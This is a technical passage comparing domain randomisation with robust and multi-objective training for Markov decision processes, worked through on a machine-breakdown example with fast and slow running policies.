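The main alternative is domain randomisation, which draws new values of uncertain parameters, such as friction and mass, for each training episode and maximises the average return. It needs no inner minimisation and works with any ordinary learning algorithm and with deterministic simulators.

Randomisation still requires choosing a width. For the machine, it picks fast running when the breakdown chance is uniform between 0 and 5%. Fast and slow running are about equal when the range is 0 to 6%, and randomisation picks slow running for wider ranges. With a range that also starts at 0, the robust policy switches to slow running when the upper end reaches 2.78%. An average can also hide a large group of bad outcomes, since fast running is the worse choice in 44% of the draws from the 0 to 5% range.

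Randomisation describes the problem better than a rectangular set when the unknown parameter stays constant, as with a robot's friction coefficient. A policy with memory can then work out which environment it is in and adapt, as in Grand-Clément's two-button example. A rectangular set allows the model to change at every step, and Blesch and Eisenhauer point out that this rules out learning about a common cause from experience.

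The robust method is stronger when the designer can't list the parameters or has no basis for choosing a distribution over them. A KL or chi-square ball covers every sufficiently small reweighting of the possible next states, whatever its cause.

Few experiments directly compare robust training with domain randomisation. Satheesh and colleagues include a baseline called domain randomisation, but all their baselines vary the KL radius, so this one apparently randomises the radius rather than the physics. Its weak results on three of the four robots are therefore not evidence about standard domain randomisation.

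A designer can also compare policies on several criteria at once. *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters* (Scheftelowitsch and Hashemi, 2017) objects that preparing for an unlikely worst case can lose reward everywhere else. It computes the policies that no other policy beats on the worst, average and best case together. When the chance of a breakdown is between 0 and 5%, fast running scores 6.90 in the worst case, 8.26 on average and 10 in the best case, while slow running scores 8 in all three. Neither policy is ruled out, so the designer still has to choose, but can see how much reward each one gives up.

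An intermediate option is to put the ball around the distribution of environments instead of around each transition. The adversary can then make bad environments more likely but must keep one environment for the whole episode. For small radii, the chi-square objective is a policy's average return minus √σ times the standard deviation of its return across environments. That standard deviation is 0.89 for fast running over the range from 0 to 5%, so slow running becomes better at σ = 0.084. At σ = 0 the method is domain randomisation, and as σ grows it approaches the worst case over the range. The method is harder to compute because the uncertainty set links the transitions of different states, so step-by-step planning no longer applies.
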